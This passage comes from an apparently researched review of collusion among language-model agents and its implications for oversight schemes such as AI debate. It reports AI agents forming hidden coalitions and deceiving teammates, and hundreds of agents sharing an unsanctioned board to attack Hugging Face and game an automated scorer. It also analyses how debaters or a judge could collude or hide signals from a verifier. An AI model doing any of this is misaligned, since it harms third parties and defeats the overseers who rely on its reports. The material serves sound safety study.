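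Across the remaining games, the method flagged 11,008 agreements, and players made the agreed move in 8,344 (76%) of them. This percentage is only a rough measure of loyalty, because some players would have made the same move without a deal. Also, if the method was as accurate as in the test, over a third of the flagged agreements never existed.

Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each agreement by its strategic value to both players and by how likely each thought the other was to honour it. They ranked it against alternative orders for the same units. Agreements that players kept ranked first 74% of the time, compared with 26% for those they broke. An agreement's value to each side therefore helps predict whether it will last, as the condition about outside offers suggests. A monitor looking for a coalition working against a team's task would face the same difficulty, and its members would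 have more reason to disguise their agreement.

### Alliances without a stated agreement

Researchers can also infer alliances from votes. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents proposed laws for dilemmas about AI, argued for them and voted over five rounds. An agent earned 10 points if its proposal won and 5 if it tied. Some groups had five copies of one model, and others had ten different models. All the models were openly available and are now old.

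Agents in same-model groups returned a vote from the previous round 45% of the time, compared with 16% in mixed groups. Group size explains part of this gap, because an agent voting at random would return a vote 20% of the time in a same-model group of five and 10% in a mixed group of ten. Group size fully explains another reported difference, that votes linked 25% of the possible pairs in same-model groups and 11% in mixed ones. Hota and Jokinen interpret this as denser support within same-model groups, but five votes spread over 20 possible links always make 25%, and ten spread over 90 make 11%.

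Returning votes also did not make alliances last longer. After first joining a winning bloc, agents stayed in it for 53% of the remaining rounds in same-model groups and 55% in mixed ones. Copies of one model also voted for their own proposals more often, which does not suggest a close alliance. Hota and Jokinen nevertheless describe bloc stability as elevated in the same-model groups in their discussion section, though they present the same-model results as descriptive only, since each model had just one run per dilemma.

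In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured stability by asking agents whether they wanted to switch groups. Six agents, running on three models from 2024, sorted themselves into groups to answer questions. A grouping was Nash-stable if no single agent preferred to move to another group or work alone. With a plain prompt, 41.8% of runs ended in a stable grouping. A general instruction to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that walked agents through each group's skills, value and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%. With the detailed prompt, agents also gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, up from 64%.

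These figures describe preferences that agents stated, and no outsider tried to bribe them. A formula set each group's value, and the members always shared it equally, so they had nothing to bargain over. Under the same equal-sharing rule, a pair in the majority game becomes safe from any joint betrayal. If A and B form a pair, each gets 50, and C can't tempt either of them away because it can't offer more than 50.

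The pair of A and B still fails Guo and colleagues' test, because C would rather join them for a third of the prize than stay alone with nothing, and the test doesn't require A and B to agree to let C in. The group of all three passes because any agent that left alone would get nothing, even though any two could leave together and get 50 each. A high rate of Nash stability therefore doesn't show that a group would hold together if two members could leave together, or if an outsider could offer one member a larger share.

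## Hidden coalitions inside a team with a shared task

A coalition can also form inside a team whose members share a goal. Teammates are supposed to coordinate, so a pact between two of them is easy to mistake for ordinary teamwork. The third party that may lose is the rest of the team, and the principal also loses if the shared work suffers.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for auditing teams of language-model agents for this kind of collusion. The framework has three settings. In the first, agents acting for software engineers each choose a ticket, a small job such as testing or documentation. In the second, hospital departments schedule patients while a "provisioner" moves supplies around. In the third, agents arrange meetings. The agents discuss their plans for several rounds before each commits to its own choices.

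### What a coalition costs the team

The team's score is a known formula, so the researchers can calculate what would have happened if some agents had chosen differently, without rerunning the conversation. Let F be the score, x* the outcome without a coalition, and x′ the outcome when a coalition makes its own choices. The coalition is collusive to degree Δ if

F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ, with Δ greater than 0.

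Ideally, x* would be the best possible outcome. Agents often fail to reach it, so in practice the comparison is with what a team achieves under the same procedure when nobody colludes.

Suppose agents A, B and C each take one of four tickets. The table uses invented numbers to show what each would earn. If two agents take the same ticket, neither earns anything from it. The team's score is the sum of the three rewards.

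| | Login | Tests | Search | Docs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

The team does best if A takes Login, B takes Tests and C takes Search, for a score of 6 + 5 + 10 = 21. If A and B privately agree to maximise their combined reward, A claims Tests and B claims Search before C can choose. Together they earn 9 + 4 = 13 instead of 11. C is left with Login and earns 4 instead of 10. The team's score falls to 17, so Δ is 4. The pact needs both members, because A can't have Tests unless B gives it up, and B has no reason to do that unless it counts A's reward as well as its own.

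Nakamura and colleagues measure the coalition's success by its "coalition advantage", the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. In the example, the coalition advantage is zero, even though A and B gained 2. C has no regret because it could do no better than Login with Tests and Search taken, and A and B have no regret either.

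If A and B also convince C that someone else is handling Login, C takes Docs and earns 1. It could have earned 4, so its regret and the coalition advantage are both 3. The team's score falls to 14. This formula detects a coalition that misleads its teammates, but it can give zero when a coalition harms the team by simply taking the best jobs first.

### A private channel with no instruction to collude

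In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents an extra channel that their teammates couldn't read. The agents' instructions stayed the same and didn't hint that they should collude. In a second version, the researchers told the two agents they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward. They tested 19 models, each from ten random starting points, and compared the results with teams that had only a public channel. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

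| Change from teams with only a public channel | Private channel alone | Private channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

*COLOSSEUM* says in its abstract that most models tend to collude when they get a secret channel. But even if the channel had no effect, coalition advantage would rise by chance in about half of the 19 models, and in 11 or more of them about a third of the time.

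The averages in the appendix are more informative. The private channel raised the collusion rating, which reflects the agents' conversations, by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage, which reflects their choices, rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19. The true effect could easily be zero or negative, so there is no reliable evidence that the agents' choices changed.

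GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. The researchers picked it for a larger test because its coalition advantage had risen a lot in the first one. Over 50 starting points, the advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because choosing a model for its high score makes another high score more likely to be partly luck, especially if the 50 starting points include the original ten. Larger models tended to show less of this effect than smaller ones.

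### Is dividing up the work collusion?

Nakamura and colleagues use the term "unprompted collusion" for agents that behave as though pursuing a coalition's goal that nobody gave them. The term is a poor fit for their example of a message from an agent that was not told to collude. In a classroom scenario, the agent tells its partner that it will copy a poster because the job is a high priority and suits its skills. It agrees that the partner should take another job and suggests that they "avoid duplicates and cover more ground".

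A good teammate would say the same thing. The message contains no plan to mislead anyone or to leave the others with the worst jobs, and avoiding duplicates helps the whole team. It would be evidence of collusion only if the division left the team worse off, as A and B's did in the example, and we can't tell that from the message alone. The researchers describe its language as benign and put the strength of its collusive aim at about zero. Their definition of unprompted collusion requires more than zero, so the example doesn't meet it.

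By contrast, in a message from a pair instructed to collude, one agent proposes to "keep nudging the others about posters" so that the two can avoid the heavy work.

This ambiguity also affects the ratings. On one of the judge's three scales, mild coordination that could be normal cooperation scores 2 out of 5, and clear coordination "consistent with collusion" scores 3. Giving two agents a place to talk about their tasks could therefore raise the rating even if they only talked about avoiding duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of more room to communicate. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone could read would help separate the two.

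The judge agreed fairly well with human raters on that scale, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The correlations were only 0.37 and 0.42 on two scales covering attempts to influence or deceive other agents, and the human raters also agreed less with one another on those two.

### Plans that the agents did not carry out

Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that did little for the coalition, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". When colluding Kimi K2 agents gained little in the ticket setting, the researchers let them choose first to test whether the setting was limiting their gains. This didn't significantly improve their results, which suggests that they had better options and failed to take them.

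A simple instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward raised coalition advantage more than instructions to deceive and manipulate teammates did. An auditor who read only the messages would overestimate the damage these pairs did, but the team's score alone might not reveal the attempt to collude.

### The coalition's position, goal and powers of persuasion

In the hospital setting, a coalition's success depended heavily on whether it included the provisioner, which controls supplies that everyone needs. The researchers told the coalitions in this setting what to aim for, and measured the team's overall regret, where 0 is the best possible result.

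Coalitions that included the provisioner benefited whether they tried to stay covert or pursued their own reward without regard for the team. The team's overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as with no coalition. The principal therefore suffered little or no measurable loss, and the Δ test would hardly detect these coalitions. They could still have harmed teammates by shifting reward away from them. Overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 only when the coalition tried to damage the team even if doing so reduced its own reward. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to help themselves or hurt the team.

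Persuasion had less consistent effects. In the ticket setting, the researchers tested three tactics: presenting a bad choice as helpful, claiming authority, and offering a favour and asking for one in return. They conclude that persuasion generally helps a coalition, but across 27 combinations of model, network and tactic, the coalition's average regret fell in 13 and rose in 14. Claims of authority and exchanges of favours sometimes more than doubled regret, because both colluders went after the same ticket. Misleading help was the safest tactic for the coalition, never raising its regret by more than about 40%.

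How the agents are connected may matter more than the tactic the coalition uses. Persuasion reduced the coalition's regret in seven of nine cases when the agents were connected through one central agent, but in only three of nine when all agents could talk to each other, and three of nine in a random network. Each result averages only five starting points, so some of this pattern could be due to chance.

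In the meeting setting, colluders spread a false claim that another agent was away all week. The more colluders repeated the claim about the same agent, the more their teammates believed it. When each colluder lied about a different agent, teammates believed the claims less, but the schedule suffered more. Agents in well-connected networks could check a claim with others nearby and often rejected it.

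### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents shared an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

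These agents had separate tasks but worked for the same principal. Their coordination was collusion under both parts of the definition because it harmed an outsider and defeated the purpose of the test.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and their main motive was to trick the automated scorer into passing them, not money or hostility towards people. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. In its edition of the same report (2026), Redwood Research adds that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

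These agents' willingness to sacrifice their own scores to help one another doesn't fit the model of a price-fixing pact, in which each seller cooperates only while doing so is profitable. A rule that makes betrayal profitable may have less effect on such agents.

The incident shows that a very large coalition can form and divide work without a person organising it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments. Once the attack had picked up, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in.

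But the figure of 700 out of 1,200 can't be used to estimate how willing agents in general are to collude, because the investigators analysed only agents that had used the board, and those that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, attributes most of the activity to a single internal OpenAI model and only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody ran the same agents with solvable tasks, or without the board, for comparison. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

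### Would highly capable systems collude against people?

Some proposals for controlling very capable AI systems play them off against each other, for example by asking one system to look for deception in another's work. The people in charge are then the third party that benefits from the rivalry. Critics of these proposals expect the systems to collude instead. Their argument has five premises:

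1. The systems want something different from what the people want.
2. Their goals are not exact opposites, so some joint plan is better for all of them than exposing one another.
3. They are capable enough to find such a plan, even if people designed the arrangement to prevent it.
4. Each can predict the others well enough to cooperate only with those that will cooperate in return.
5. People can't predict the systems that well, so they can neither join the pact nor break it up in time.

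The second premise is weaker than it may seem. Suppose two systems each value gaining control at 1, the other gaining control at 0, and both being shut down at 0. If they expose each other and people shut both down, each gets 0. If they cooperate against the people and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. They would be indifferent between these options only if each disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own, which would make the contest between them zero-sum.

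Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejects the claim that collusion is inevitable. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later adaptation of his argument, lists conditions that make collusion fragile:

- There are many systems, and a single defector is enough to ruin the plan.
- The systems have different training histories and opposed objectives.
- They can communicate only through a few limited channels.
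- Each makes one-off decisions and sees little of what the others do.
- They lack shared knowledge of the situation they are in.

These conditions mostly target the third and fourth premises. Drexler argues that the conditions are also practical, because having several different systems propose answers and others criticise them is a good way to get better answers anyway.

Using more systems can help a great deal if they decide independently. Suppose each of 20 systems has a 90% chance of going along with a plan that fails if any of them refuses. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the 20 are copies that always make the same choice, the probability is 90%, the same as for one system. With five copies each of four models that decide independently, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The probability therefore depends on the number of independent decisions, and the critics'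 fourth premise implies that even different systems may not decide independently.

Having many systems does less to prevent collusion if a plot needs only some of them. A dictator may prefer a small inner circle because a larger one gives plotters more potential allies. The attack on Hugging Face went ahead even though most of the agents in the test took no part. Drexler's first condition therefore depends on giving every checker the power to stop the plan, and on someone acting when a checker raises the alarm.

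Critics also doubt that people can reliably create the other conditions. Many models learn from much of the same text, and systems connected to the internet may find channels that nobody intended. Opposed rewards in training don't guarantee opposed goals, because a system may learn a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. Drexler needs only to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. But anyone relying on his argument has to show that their own arrangement meets the conditions.

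The critics' first and fifth premises are also open to objection. If the systems' goals differ from each other as much as from people's, there is no obvious reason why the coalition would include all the AI systems and no people. In the majority game, any two of the three players can combine, and a system that partly shares people's aims might prefer to side with them. The critics reply that a pact without enforcement requires each member to predict the others, and that people would be too bad at this to be admitted.

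The experiments address only part of this dispute. In their main test, Nakamura and colleagues relaxed one of Drexler's conditions, limited communication, which changed what agents said more clearly than what they did. Most of the teams were copies of one model, and the agents had no opposed rewards, so the results provide little evidence about diversity or rivalry. The larger models tended to collude less, which is mild evidence against the idea that collusion increases with capability, but none of the agents came close to the abilities assumed in the third and fourth premises.

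The July incident is stronger evidence that attempts to isolate agents can fail. It doesn't test Drexler's full proposal, because the agents were mostly copies of one model, could communicate freely once they found the board, and shared an interest in fooling the scorer. Neither case tests whether very different systems with opposed goals would cooperate without communicating, which is where Drexler and his critics disagree most.

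Drexler's conditions offer the least protection when only two systems check each other, particularly if they are copies of the same model and each can read everything the other writes. Many proposals for AI systems to debate before a judge use this arrangement.

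## What a judge gains from opposed debaters, and loses when they collude

In AI debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who may know much less than either of them, and the judge relies on their rivalry to find out who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Both debaters see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater benefits from exposing the other's errors. The judge's third-party advantage is the accuracy it gains from having two opposed debaters rather than a single adviser or two debaters who avoid challenging each other.

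An example from Irving and colleagues shows how a judge could check a claim far beyond its own abilities. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge can't count them, but it can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice also gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after about 20 splits, only one number is left for the judge to test. The method depends entirely on Bob, because if he says nothing, the judge sees only Alice's unchallenged total.

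### What the design depends on

Debate helps the judge only if

- the debaters have opposed rewards, so that each gains by exposing the other
- a debater can show the flaw in a false answer
- the judge recognises a flaw once a debater has shown it.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting. They want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Self-play, in which one model argues both sides, achieves this. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. Self-play and this access can help a debater expose its opponent, but they would also help two debaters cooperate.

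How much a judge gains from an opposed debater depends on the judge's own ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers have a serious flaw, and a judge with a single adviser accepts all 100, so it is right 70 times. An opposed debater can show the flaw in 27 of the 30 bad answers. If the judge recognises 80% of these flaws, it rejects about 22 bad answers. The debater will also attack good answers, and if these attacks persuade the judge 10% of the time, the judge wrongly rejects 7 good answers. It is now right about 85 times, a third-party advantage of 15 answers in 100. If unfounded attacks persuaded the judge 35% of the time, it would do better without the opposed debater. AI judges may be worse at this than people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate led people, but not weaker models, to correct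 their judgments.

Irving and colleagues tested the design on images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, because informed agents chose the pixels in the debate, while the baseline pixels were random. The experiment also couldn't test collusion, because one debater had to be honest.

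*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses better baselines. It compares debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single adviser, and with judging the answer alone, and finds that debate helps weak judges reward stronger models.

### Advisers with something to gain

Economists had already studied whether competition between biased advisers brings out the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that when parties provide verifiable information to influence a decision, a decision-maker who knows enough about the subject and what the parties want may not need competition. For example, a buyer who knows that a seller could prove a car's condition can treat silence as a sign that the car is bad, which gives the seller of a good car a reason to show the proof. If the decision-maker lacks this knowledge, competition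 is not generally enough to bring out the truth, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

The judge in an AI debate usually lacks information about what a stronger system could have shown, so it depends on the debaters' opposition to each other, which a pact between them removes.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) studies advisers who can lie without penalty and cannot prove what they say. It shows that if the decision involves more than one dimension, a decision-maker with several advisers can generally learn everything they know, however biased they are. Suppose a town is choosing the budget and location of a bridge. One adviser wants to spend 2 million more than the town needs but is unbiased about the location. The other wants the bridge 2 km too far east but is unbiased about the budget. The town can ask each adviser only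 about the matter on which that adviser is unbiased, so neither gains by lying.

This works only if the advisers don't make a deal. Each adviser's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants, added up over both matters. If both are honest, each loses 2² = 4 and the town loses nothing. If one exaggerates the budget by 1 million in return for the other moving the bridge 1 km east, each adviser misses its target by 1 on both matters and loses 1² + 1² = 2. The town also loses 2. An adviser who reports honestly while the other keeps the deal loses only 1, so each is tempted to cheat. By the condition for a lasting pact, the deal holds if they meet repeatedly and their discount factor is at least (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

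The working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that linearly independent biases are sufficient for full honesty when losses are quadratic and the advisers report simultaneously. Two advisers' biases are linearly independent if they point neither in the same direction nor in exactly opposite ones. But some small shift in the outcome then benefits both advisers, which gives them a reason to collude. If their biases are exactly opposed, no shift benefits both. AI debate relies on exact opposition, which removes this reason to collude, but the judge then needs evidence it can check.

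Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version of Battaglini's idea in the laboratory and confirmed that two senders can convey more information than one when there are two dimensions. How much information the receiver got depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on a given dimension.

### When silence pays

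Collusion between debaters is easiest when their rewards aren't opposed. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the example of rewarding both debaters if both answers seem good. They describe the resulting incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

Suppose each debater's reward, from 0 to 1, is the judge's approval of that debater's answer, and both answers have flaws that only the debaters can see. The numbers in the table are invented, and A's reward is listed first.

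| | B stays silent | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| A exposes B | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If A alone exposes the other debater's flaw, A's reward falls from 0.9 to 0.7, perhaps because a judge who has just seen one bad answer examines the other answer more closely. Neither debater gains by being the only one to expose a flaw, so mutual silence is stable without the promises, threats or later rounds that a price-fixing pact needs. Mutual exposure is also an equilibrium, which makes this another stag hunt. Each debater does better to stay silent if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to expose it.

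Irving and colleagues reject a similar scheme, which rewards both debaters for acting honestly. The judge has no independent way to test honesty, so the two could collude on lies that sound consistent.

Silence from colluding debaters is especially harmful because the judge treats it as evidence that an answer is right. In Irving and colleagues' design, a debater with no convincing reply gives up, and its opponent's last claim stands. In the example with 100 answers, an opposed critic misses 3 of the 30 flawed ones. If the critic attacked only flawed answers and the judge recognised every flaw it was shown, 70 of the 73 unchallenged answers would be right, or 96%. If the debaters agree not to challenge each other, all 100 answers go unchallenged and only 70% are right, but a judge who doesn't know about the pact still trusts them as if 96% were. The judge would be better off with a single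 adviser if having only one made it more careful.

The judge can't detect collusion just by noticing that the debaters don't challenge each other. The rules let both give the same answer, and two honest debaters who agree on the right one have nothing to expose.

However, both debaters must stay silent to hide facts from the judge. Kovařík and Carey analyse a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge who reasons correctly from them. If the answer depends on at most N facts and each debater can reveal N, the debate leads to the truth even if only one debater has a reason to speak, because that debater can reveal everything that matters by itself.

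### Does zero-sum scoring remove the motive?

If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the debate is zero-sum, so debaters are no longer rewarded for the silence shown in the table. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debaters could use information from past debates, but argue that this doesn't change the best way to play a repeated zero-sum game.

The argument holds only if the score is all the debaters care about. Suppose silence also serves an outside aim, such as hiding a weakness that both share, and this is worth 0.1 to each of them per round. Under the pact, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 a round on average. A debater that breaks the pact by exposing the other wins for certain and gets 1. After that they oppose each other in every round and average 0.5. The pact therefore holds if

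δ ≥ (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

If the outside aim is worth g per round, the threshold is 1 − 2g. At g = 0 it is 1, so the pact fails if the debaters discount the future at all. At g = 0.25 it falls to 0.5, and once g reaches 0.5 the pact holds even in a single debate.

This calculation assumes that one debater can break the pact while the other keeps it. But two copies of a model that always make the same choice can only both stay silent and get 0.6 each, or both attack and get 0.5 each. Silence is then better whenever the outside aim is worth more than zero, even if there are no future rounds. Self-play may therefore make a pact easier to sustain, even though it is a good way to match the debaters' strength.

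In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents risked their own scores to help others, which is some evidence that such outside aims exist. But those agents weren't debating and their rewards weren't opposed, so the incident doesn't show how large g would be between debaters.

A debater may also be able to pursue an outside aim without giving up any wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a mathematical model of a debater that values both winning and a hidden aim in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The debater reports a probability for each step of a long calculation. Its opponent can challenge any report, but the challenge succeeds only if the error exceeds a fixed tolerance. The debater can therefore adjust its reports slightly up or down to convey information unrelated to the question and still win. Each report conveys very little, but the total information conveyed can grow in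 proportion to the number of rounds.

This requires no agreement between the debaters, because the opponent would lose if it challenged an error within the tolerance. Holland and colleagues suggest also checking for small errors that persist across rounds, which leaves the debater less room for such errors but makes more work for the verifier.

Debaters might even abolish the zero-sum score. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the system running the debate so that both sides win forever. They reply that the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. But zero-sum scoring gives the opponent a reason to do so only if it doubts that the hack will succeed. Reporting the attempt brings a score of 1 now and an average of 0.5 in later rounds, while going along with a successful hack brings 1 every round.

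### Can a listener use disagreement?

Even if the debaters contradict each other, the judge has to work out whom to believe. Anthropic tested a related skill in August 2026. A Claude agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on four scripted "scouts" whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

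Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies. One trusted every scout and averaged the reports. The other ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two policies. As the liar lied more often in the routing task, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

The best models can therefore use contradictions between sources without being told to look for them. But the scouts followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show whether opposed rewards would produce useful contradictions. The liar also had no accomplice. If all four scouts reported on the same fact and two told the same lie, each scout would disagree with two others, and the policy of ignoring any scout that two others contradict would reject all four.

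Being more suspicious isn't a complete solution, because a judge that dismisses lone dissenters would dismiss a debater that told the truth by breaking a pact with the others. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, and each fact favoring the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Some of these failures may have occurred because agents never mentioned what they alone knew, and others because the rest of the group didn't believe an agent that did.

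### Misleading a judge with true statements

Colluding agents can mislead a listener without saying anything false. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group of agents could do this in public, without sending the listener secret messages. The group chose true posts about real news events and presented them to suggest a conclusion that the posts didn't establish. A separate agent, acting as a neutral analyst, then read the posts and judged whether the conclusion was true.

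Across 14 models, analysts running on proprietary models accepted the suggested claims 74.4% of the time on average, and those running on open-weight models 70.6%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the least susceptible, at 42.4%. In a larger account of the work, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report that another AI judge, given the analysts' reports and access to the original posts, still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the claims, depending on the group of models. A majority vote of five analysts accepted 59.6% to 75.0%. The five had read the same posts, so their agreement added little independent evidence.

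*Lying with Truths* also concludes that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, but its evidence is mixed. Asking two open models to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points. But among the proprietary models, the more capable ones tended to be less susceptible. Acceptance was 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku and 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. All of these models are well behind today's leading models.

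The acceptance rates don't directly measure false beliefs, because some claims were unverified rumours rather than known falsehoods. In a few of the published examples, the posts come close to stating the claim, so accepting it doesn't seem unreasonable.

On one news event, the group succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single agent given one prompt. Collusion may not explain the whole difference, because the group also revised its work repeatedly, and a single agent with the same chance to revise might have done better. The group's members also all served the same attacker, so none of them had a reason to defect. The experiment therefore shows how a pact could affect a judge, but it didn't test whether rivals would form one.

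The main lesson for debate is that a critic has to show a flaw in a connection the listener makes for itself, which checking each statement separately would miss. An opposed debater could point out that the connection is missing, but two colluding debaters could both choose not to mention it. Neither paper tested an analyst with access to a rival who gained by exposing the gap, which would have measured the analyst's third-party advantage.

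Hu, He and colleagues instead built a program that warns the agent when posts promote a claim but no single post directly supports it. The warnings raised the accuracy of the agents' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But the program can also cast doubt on sound claims. When the researchers presented non-rumour claims in the same way, the program found direct support for only 38.8% of them.

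### When the judge joins the pact

A pact between one debater and an AI judge harms the other debater and the principal who relies on the verdict. Giving the debaters opposed rewards doesn't prevent such a pact, because the judge decides who gets the reward. The situation resembles the three-player coin game, in which two players could gain only at the third's expense.

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, a debater with an even chance of winning would offer up to 0.5 for a guaranteed win. If the judge took bids from both debaters, each would offer up to 1, because the choice would be between certain victory and certain defeat. The judge could then keep almost the entire prize, like the mediator that sold its recommendation to the higher bidder.

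This assumes that the judge wants something a debater can offer. The digit classifier in Irving and colleagues' experiment was a fixed program, so a debater could fool it but not bribe it. A language-model agent that remembers past cases, or shares aims with one of the debaters, might be open to an offer. Kovařík and Carey model the judge as part of the rules, not as a player with a payoff, so their model can't represent such a bargain. They do warn that debaters might try bribery or coercion, and that a promise or threat can work even if the debater can't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it can.

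Separating the debaters would not prevent this kind of pact. In the simulated auctions where sellers couldn't message each other, some made deals with buyers instead. Debaters must be able to address the judge, so that channel can't simply be closed.

No published experiment appears to have tested a pact between a debater and an AI judge. The closest evidence is in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which found that models tend to prefer defending positions that suit the judge's persona over positions that match their own prior beliefs. This was not collusion, because the judge agreed to nothing, but it could harm the principal in a similar way, by producing a verdict that only confirms what the judge already thought. To test for a pact, an experimenter could use questions with known answers and compare how often the judge sides with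 a debater who is wrong when the two have a private channel and when they don't.

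## Why opposed debaters can still fail the judge

Two debaters who never collude can still leave the judge no better off. Their rivalry helps only if the best way to win is to show the judge something true and the judge can recognise it as true.

### Winning instead of informing

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how pressure to win changes a discussion. Four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, proposed answers to the same task over several rounds. One version was an ordinary discussion. In the other, a survival prompt told each agent that the discussion was zero-sum, that only one agent could win, and that the loser would be "removed from the platform".

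Another model scored the answers for boasting, personal attacks, inflammatory language and flattery. Under the survival prompt, the combined score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on hard search questions, from 0.25 to 1.15 on research proposals, and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. The answers also got worse. Factuality in the table is the average rating, from 0 (false) to 1 (true), that a model gave the answers' claims after searching for evidence.

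| Task and measure | Ordinary discussion | Survival prompt | Survival prompt with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions (accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals (factuality) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays (factuality) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The damage was greatest on the two tasks with no single correct answer. On the search questions, a group of ten agents under the survival prompt scored 0.23, almost the same as a group of four in ordinary discussion.

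The fair judge commented after each round on the correctness, clarity and novelty of the proposals. This reduced the scores for bad behaviour to 0.08, 0.55 and 0.71, but accuracy on the search questions halved. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments pushed the agents towards agreement and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. A biased judge, which favoured certain agents whatever they wrote, received more flattery.

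This result is a warning about high stakes, but the experiment didn't test debate as Irving and colleagues designed it. The agents weren't assigned answers to defend, and the researchers scored the agents' answers rather than a judge's verdicts. The prompt also combined a zero-sum contest with a threat of removal, so either could have caused the change.

### Do rivals have a reason to say anything useful?

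*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rivalry itself is part of the problem. In its model, a question has two possible answers, and each debater gains if the judge picks the one it defends. If both debaters say the same things whether or not they are true, a judge who reasons correctly ignores them, so neither gains by saying something informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The judge then makes as many mistakes as it would without the debate.

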